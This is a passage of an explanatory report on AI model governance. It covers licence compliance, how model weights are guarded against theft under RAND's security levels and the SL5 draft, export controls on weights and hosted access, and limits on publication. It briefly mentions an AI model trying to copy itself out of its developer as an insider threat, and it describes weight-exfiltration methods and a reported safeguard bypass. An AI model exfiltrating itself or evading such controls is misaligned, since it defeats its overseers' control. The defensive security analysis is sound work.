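| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to project | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to project | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The 35.5% is a share of links, so a project that uses several models can count several times. Most of these conflicts involved a model with an AI-specific licence in a project whose licence allowed almost anything. Projects kept an AI-specific licence in only 0.4% of cases. The European Commission's rules give a much lower rate because they were written for ordinary software and miss the use restrictions in AI licences.

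Many of the conflicts may not be breaches. A project can lawfully release its own code under a permissive licence if it includes the model's terms. Some projects contain only the model's name, and each user downloads the weights from Hugging Face under the original terms. Jewitt and colleagues found that choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects, which suggests carelessness more than defiance. Either way, someone who reads only the project's licence will not learn of the model's restrictions. Neither study looked at whether people used the models for forbidden purposes.

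A developer that found a breach might also be unable to use the reasoning in Jacobsen's case, which depends on copyright. Whether copyright covers model weights is disputed, because a training program sets their values. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it.

### Why companies comply and anonymous users do not

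Someone deciding whether to copy a program can compare its price with the cost of getting caught multiplied by the chance of it happening. Suppose a company would save $30,000 on licences and has a 10% chance of getting caught. Copying loses money on average if getting caught would cost more than $300,000. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. For a home user who saves $60 and has a one in 100,000 chance of getting caught, the cost would have to exceed $6 million.

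Companies are also easier to catch. They have a known address, employees who may report them and property that a court can seize. Many need technical support from the vendor, and a prospective buyer of the business may inspect its licences.

Some AI licences are written with this difference in mind. Meta's Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Meta could easily name the few companies that large, and they had lawyers who would read the terms. A fraudster running the same model on a private computer would break Meta's rules on use, but Meta would have no way to see it.

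Copyright owners who can't find a copier often turn to the businesses the copier depends on. Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib* reports such a case from November 2026, against a website that distributed pirated books. The publishers won by default because the defendant did not contest the case, and they may be unable to collect the money. The judge also ordered hosting companies and internet providers to disable the site's addresses. But the Supreme Court had limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying earlier that year, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026).

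## How are model weights guarded against theft?

A developer that sells only hosted access worries mainly about theft. Licence terms matter little to it, because its customers never receive the weights. A thief with enough chips could run the model where the developer could not monitor it. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and redistribute the altered model.

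Model weights have to be in several places at once. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), lists five settings that need protection: the machines that train the model, the systems on which researchers modify it, the systems that run it for the company's internal use, those that run the public service, and any computers where another organisation runs its own copy. Engineers, data-centre staff and suppliers' employees may have access to the weights, and anyone who takes over the account of a person with access can reach them too.

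Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets because they fill terabytes and people who work with a model usually need only its outputs. A model's architecture is harder to guard because an engineer can memorize it, and many engineers have to know it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to seizing the building by military force. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

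RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. The experts judged how feasible each method was for each class, assuming a target with the security of an average technology company. Each security level is the protection needed to stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Strongest attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
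|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that hinders copying | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted memory | 4 |
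| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Complete isolation from outside networks | 8 |

Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security is little help if an employee takes a bribe or someone leaves a spare copy on a poorly protected server.

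The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. The rows for SL4 and SL5 are therefore a compromise between differing views. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

The main follow-up comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI companies. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's top level into draft requirements and hope to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. They describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

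RAND's scale is still in use, but the experts scored attackers as they were in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. If AI lets a criminal group do what only a state could do two years ago, the defences listed under SL3 no longer give a company the protection that SL3 is supposed to provide.

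### Fewer copies and fewer people

A company usually starts by moving all copies of the weights to a few closely watched systems, because it cannot monitor copies scattered across its network. Laboratories keep select agents in similar custody, and in both cases the controls do not cover undeclared copies.

The company can then reduce the number of people with access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The company can partly resolve this conflict by having staff work through a program that lets them run or adjust the model but not extract the weights.

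If a sensitive action requires two people's approval, a thief needs two disloyal employees instead of one. Suppose 100 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance a year of working for a thief. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.5%, while the chance that at least two do is about 0.5%. With 20 people, the chances fall to about 2% and 0.02%.

These figures are based on the assumptions that employees become disloyal independently of one another and that the second person checks a request before approving it. But an intelligence service that has recruited one employee may deliberately look for a second, and an intruder who has taken over two employees' accounts does not need either of them to be disloyal.

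Vetting is meant to lower the 0.1%. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of access. Employees and their referees would be interviewed for the upper grades, and at least two cleared people would be present wherever the most sensitive hardware is. They call this the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearance, but are unsure whether it is enough without government help. The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as another insider threat, and many of the same defences would hinder it.

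### Protecting weights while the model runs

Encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to work with the unencrypted weights to run the model at a useful speed. Confidential computing confines the unencrypted weights to a protected part of the hardware. The chip first uses a built-in key to prove that it is running approved software. It then receives the encrypted weights and decrypts them in memory that the rest of the machine can't read, so an intruder who controls the server sees only encrypted data.

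RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. It requires a company to trust the chip's designer, and Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the current products. The memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Vendors also do not claim that their designs withstand physical attacks on the hardware. An intruder might also extract the weights by combining several individually approved operations. *AI Security Priorities* includes research on stronger hardware for places where confidential computing is not good enough.

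### Limiting how fast data can leave

Because model weights are large files, a data centre can also protect them by limiting the speed of its outbound connection. A thief who gets past every other defence then still needs a long time to send the file. The time is the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits each takes up 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes. Sending it takes about three hours at one gigabit a second, or about 130 days at one megabit a second.

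A cap enforced by hardware works even if nobody notices the theft. The thief also has to go undetected for the whole four months, and by then the developer or a competitor may have a better model.

The calculation assumes that the thief sends the file as it is. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that compression designed for theft can greatly shorten the transfer. If a thief could compress the model above to one bit per parameter, the transfer would take about 32 days instead of 130, though the model would probably lose some quality. The paper examines possible countermeasures, including making weights harder to compress and a "moving target" defence, in which the developer keeps changing the weights so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together.

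The more serious difficulty with capping outgoing data is legitimate traffic. The SL5 draft's section *Prevent Exfiltration* assumes that the weights are much larger than anything the company needs to send out, and calls for other controls where this is untrue. Suppose a public service sends out a million tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about four bytes each. Its answers would total 1.4 terabytes every four days. A cap loose enough for that service would also let out weights of that size in four days, if the thief could disguise them as answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps, which some considered extremely useful and cheap, and others ineffective and very disruptive.

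A company can reduce its legitimate traffic. The SL5 draft suggests processing results next to the model and sending out only what someone needs, for example by removing the model's working notes from each answer. This is easier for a model that a few hundred researchers use than for one with millions of customers.

A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. RAND's SL5 therefore includes device inspections and supervision of everyone who enters.

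### Why many data centres are harder to protect

Developers usually train models on purpose-built clusters that they control closely. To serve customers they need far more sites, including rented chips in shared data centres, according to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising how the weights are arranged in a chip's memory. The same weights file also stays in use there through millions of requests, so a thief has plenty of time to find it.

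Each site with a full copy of the model is another place to steal it from, with its own guards, technicians and equipment suppliers. Extra sites also weaken the cap on outgoing data. If 30 data centres each have a limit of one megabit per second, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different thirtieth of the file from each and copy the whole model in a little over four days.

The SL5 draft would keep each group of machines that can access the weights in a single building. To move more data between buildings than the cap allows, the company would have to carry it on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out training a model across several distant sites, because the sites normally have to exchange large amounts of data continually. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance connections could be made secure enough to resist attacks by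 a state.

### Where companies stand in 2026

Developers seldom claim to meet a particular RAND level. Anthropic, which has published more than most about its plans, aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its weights, but does not promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In 2025 it described its new security measures, which included limits on outgoing data and approval by two people, as protection against non-state attackers.

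*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It says some of Anthropic's measures are closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run, but Anthropic's data limits operate in the network, while SL4 would require them in hardware. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, based largely on what the companies have published. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection between about SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model could do. Some other developers had made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

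Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says that stricter requirements may be impossible for the company to meet alone. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype systems, without the accompanying physical security, to test how much isolation would slow its work. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon and to complete most of a long list of other improvements by July 2027.

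On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

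The delay protected the next model from theft while it lasted, because there were no weights to steal. It also lost Anthropic significant time against its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But pretraining is due to begin six months before Anthropic's July target for the wider improvements, so the new weights may exist before some of the planned defences are in place.

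### Stolen weights and other stolen secrets

No confirmed theft of model weights seems to have become public in 2026 or in earlier years. The leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024 began with people who had received the files legitimately. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public.

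Several known incidents involved something other than weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its hosted models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Anthropic could not have done so if the contractors had copied the weights.

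The month before, Anthropic had accidentally revealed information about Mythos Preview ahead of its launch, and then accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake released a model, but both happened at a company that puts unusual effort into security.

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole know-how about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. US prosecutors charged him in 2024 with copying hundreds of confidential files, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding pasted the information into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Documents like these are tiny compared with a model, so a limit designed to stop 1.4 terabytes from leaving would hardly have slowed him. They could help a rival reconstruct a model, although the rival would still need the chips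 and money to train it.

In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, IBTimes UK reported in *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT and Gemini Capabilities* (2026). The accusation concerned distillation, not stolen files.

### What governments require

Illinois has the newest of three similar state laws, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duty on weights starts on 1 January 2028. From then on, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes cybersecurity for unreleased weights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits, as the law firm Morrison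 Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's have much the same core requirements as Illinois's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states require developers to explain how they protect their weights, but none sets a minimum such as SL3, so a developer that promises modest protection need only provide that.

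The laws also require developers to report serious incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists unauthorised access to weights among the incidents that Illinois covers. California's definition includes access to or theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so developers there would not have to report a theft if the thief only kept the file.

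Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. The standard is vague, but a voluntary code of practice is more specific. It asks developers to plan for insiders and for outside attackers other than states, which is close to the range of attackers that SL3 covers.

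Outside checks in the United States are only beginning. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is not yet clear whether the auditors will have to examine weight security.

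RAND has outlined stricter arrangements. The government could enforce security standards on high-risk developers, or authorise developers for federal use only if they met those standards. An industry consortium could also certify its members. Authorisation for federal use would resemble the American policy on synthetic DNA, since only companies that wanted federal customers would have to comply.

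### Could any company keep out a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Successful attacks on American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme support this view, since these targets had more experience of hostile states than any software company. Other sceptics accept that extreme isolation might work but expect companies to refuse it because it would slow everyday work so much. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks give that objection some support.

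Protecting model weights is worthwhile even if the security is imperfect. RAND defines Security Level 5 (SL5) as a level at which someone could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations, which is a modest standard. Even the most capable states mount few such operations. A company that only those states could steal from, and only by making it a priority, would be much safer than one exposed to criminal syndicates and less capable intelligence agencies. RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach it.

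Money is probably not the main obstacle to protecting model weights. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Ortutay, while the attacker in the SL5 draft has at most $1 billion. Slower research and long construction times are harder to fix with money.

Isolation is more practical for models a company uses only internally, since they do not have to answer millions of customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with those models, which are often the company's most capable and may lack the safeguards of the public versions. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They hope to have SL5 available in 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

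## Does export law reach model weights and hosted models?

The United States first put model weights under export control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. A Commerce Department rule added category 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting them would have required a licence, with exceptions for recipients based in close allies. The rule left out open-weight models because nobody can contain a model once it is public, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, because people abroad could already download a better model.

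The rule controlled the model weights, so a company could have kept selling hosted access to a controlled model. In practice the rule never affected anyone. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. When the government wanted to restrict two models a year later, it had no working entry on the control list to apply.

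### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems against attack.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone within hours, while its older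 models kept working.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the finding mattered.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By his account, the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

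Anthropic said the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 found a number of vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code.

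If that is right, the order denied foreigners very little, because they could get the same help from models it did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result and ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so anyone who has the Amazon report can repeat the comparison. The government has offered less to check. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says researchers from that same body tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. (Strong safeguards can still have a serious hole, so the two statements don't quite contradict each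 other.)

Earlier in the year the government had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparably capable models from other companies. That makes it harder to read the order as a general policy on dangerous models.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to allow Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (his letter, quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

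In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. It had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models, and staff and computing power to help test them.

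The settlement dealt with what the model would do for any user, whatever their nationality, although the order had treated foreigners as the danger.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Under American export rules, a foreign national is broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer in Boston with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, while a colleague on a work visa could not have. Nothing in an ordinary account distinguishes them. An internet address suggests where a user is, and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither shows citizenship.

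Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It could in principle have asked for passports, but the order took effect immediately and the company said the model had been released to hundreds of millions of people. Many users also reach a model through another company's software, so Anthropic may not know who they are.

Reddie raises the possibility that a complete shutdown also served a political purpose for Anthropic. The company turned off Mythos 5 too, although it knew that model's few customers by name. But even a named American customer may have foreign employees. The clearance of 26 June therefore listed approved organisations and expressly covered their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's own. A hosting company can apply a list of organisations much more easily than a test of citizenship, because it has contracts with the organisations and they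 can take responsibility for their employees.

The order therefore showed that a control on hosted access can be both strong and crude. Anthropic withdrew a model worldwide in an evening, which no one could have done with weights that people had already downloaded. But the withdrawal cut off Americans as well as foreigners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

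### The licence requirement

The order was lawful only if the government had the power to require a licence for these models and if letting a foreigner use them counted as an export.

A licence requirement usually comes from the control list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security changes by publishing a rule. The Bureau can act more quickly by telling one company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once. Rozenshtein notes that the Bureau had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

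The letter to Anthropic stretched this power. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce relied on a provision about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce didn't explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems to fit the letter's purpose better. Anthropic might have had a defence in the exclusion for published software, but it is far from obvious that a hosted model counts as published.

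### Is a query an export?

Exporting usually means sending or taking an item out of the country. The deemed-export rule, which also affects biosecurity testing, also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export.

A "release" has to reveal the technology, for instance by letting someone inspect it or explaining it to them. The Bureau said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

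Weights fit these definitions well. A company that sends the file to Toronto has exported it. If it gives the file to a Canadian employee in San Francisco, it has probably made a deemed export to Canada. In each case the recipient has the weights and can run the model without the company. The "E" in 4E091 classifies weights as technology, which matters because the deemed-export rule excludes programs in the form a computer runs.

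But a control on weights would have done little to address the Amazon report. Rozenshtein says such a control would mainly reach Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Hosted access fits the definitions badly because the user gets only answers and never sees the weights, source code or design. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules in several advisory opinions since 2009.

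One argument for calling access an export is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this with its models, so the government could say that answers gradually give the technology away. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, with difficulty, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If that risk does not turn a transfer into a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should. The comparison does not help with users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. However, Anthropic sends those users only answers, and few of them are trying to copy a model.

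A better argument is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled. The rules define technology by its content, as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a missile part are controlled whether an engineer or an AI model wrote them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions about weapons, without trying to get around their safeguards. The testers and a specialist in the rules judged that each model gave information that would probably count as controlled, on at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct.

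*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that the exporter in such a case is the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if a user manipulated the model. Complying with the law for each answer would be very difficult, because classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours and the result depends on who receives it. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia.

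This argument would make some answers exports, but most answers contain nothing controlled. The June letter named the two models but no particular kind of answer. Rozenshtein writes that a ban on all foreign use would have to be a precaution, based on the claim that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

Under the present rules, the government has a good claim to control model weights, a fair claim to control certain answers from a model, and a weak claim to control access itself.

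### A lawsuit without a ruling

The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. Legion had lost access to the model and employed developers who worked from Canada. It argued that no export classification covered access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and also made a free-speech argument.

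Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether access is an export.

The order's weak legal basis did not delay compliance. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied the same evening, because it could have faced criminal penalties if it had refused and the order had proved lawful. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler, asked what would make the next developer cooperate, said companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. American encryption companies were in a similar position in the early 1990s, when officials could refuse a licence for secret reasons and no court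 could review the decision.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing the most advanced models, but did not think more regulation meant more security.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on the question before June, mainly because of rented chips. American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies can legally rent time on the same chips in other countries, for example in a Malaysian data centre. IAPS, a think tank, estimates that the computing power China reportedly rents this way could add at least 60% to its supply in 2026.

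The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau control remote access as well as exports. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that remote access would mean a foreign person using a network to access an item that is under American jurisdiction and located elsewhere. The access would count only if the provider knew about it or was negligent in not knowing. The Bureau would decide which items and countries to cover. The bill's sponsors are thinking of chips, but IAPS expects it could also affect how the Bureau treats access to AI models.

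The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law (2026). Rozenshtein reads the vote as a sign that the House thought a new law was needed, so it is evidence that the Bureau lacked this power in June. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but at the end of July it was still waiting for a vote. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. Freshfields thought this one had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the yearly defence bill. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

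The Act would settle whether the government may restrict hosted access. It would not help companies tell American users from foreign ones, and the negligence standard might make companies liable for not trying to distinguish them.

### China's draft

In draft rules published on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, according to Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, as Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not.

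Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts models with more than two trillion parameters. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, gives the same figure in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists two alternatives to the size test: training with 10²⁶ operations (the figure in the American rule of 2025) or a place in the global top ten for performance, use or efficiency. The draft does not specify which rankings count, so a company with a small but very good model might not know whether it needs a licence.

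The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what the government classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", regardless of model size, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*.

| | Private transfer of weights abroad | New open-weight release | Hosted access for foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
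| US rule of January 2025 (rescinded) | Licence for the most capable closed models, with exceptions for allies | Not covered | Not covered |
| US letter of June 2026 (lifted) | Licence for two named models | Did not arise | Licence for the same two models |
| Remote Access Security Act (proposed) | No change | No change | The Bureau could require a licence |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Licence for restricted models, automatic for a company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence | Not covered |

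The Chinese controls would not cover models that are already public. A company that wants to publish a new model would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it files the paperwork. So a Chinese developer would need full permission to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers, but could publish the same file worldwide with only the automatic licence.

That makes little sense as a way to keep capable models from foreigners, so it probably has another purpose. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura, in a Reuters quote carried by EconoTimes, sees a preference for keeping intellectual property and research in China while selling access abroad. Open releases also win users and prestige for Chinese companies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued in August that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how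 to balance them. The draft is milder than a restriction on foreign access to China's most advanced models, which officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

One part of the policy took effect before the final rules. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that their models were already in use around the world. The registration therefore did more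 to inform the government than to give foreigners access.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the duty to register lasts until the final list takes effect. Researchers at leading Chinese laboratories had been asking whether the rules would cover training or running a model on foreign-owned servers abroad. The government could also end automatic licences for open releases if a future model worried it, but it would have to decide before the company published the weights.

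## Can a government forbid publication?

Publication is the hardest step for a government to control. An export licence covers particular copies and recipients, but someone who posts a file online makes it available to everyone at once, which leaves the government no later transfer to license.

Punishing someone for publishing something that can be copied may deter the next publisher, but it doesn't remove the copies already made. A government therefore has to act before publication, which is when American law protects speakers most. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and judges presume that a rule or order stopping speech in advance (a prior restraint) is invalid. They prefer to let people publish and punish them afterwards if they broke the law.

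National security can justify a prior restraint, but only rarely. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

### The published exclusion

American export rules mostly avoid this conflict by not covering published material, so nobody needs a licence to send it anywhere. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including through libraries, open conferences and public websites.

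The exclusion also protects the act of publishing. According to official answers printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rules do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. A researcher could therefore send an unpublished paper to a foreign journal without a licence. The exclusion depends on whether people may pass copies on, so a model whose licence forbids redistribution might not qualify, even if anyone can download it.

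The government wrote this exclusion and can make exceptions to it. Until 2000, the main exception was encryption software in electronic form. Another, added in 2020, covers files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. In 2013, the State Department ordered a Texas group to take down such files, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The gun exception is probably the closest existing precedent for a control on published weights, because it applies to files that a machine can use without anyone reading them.

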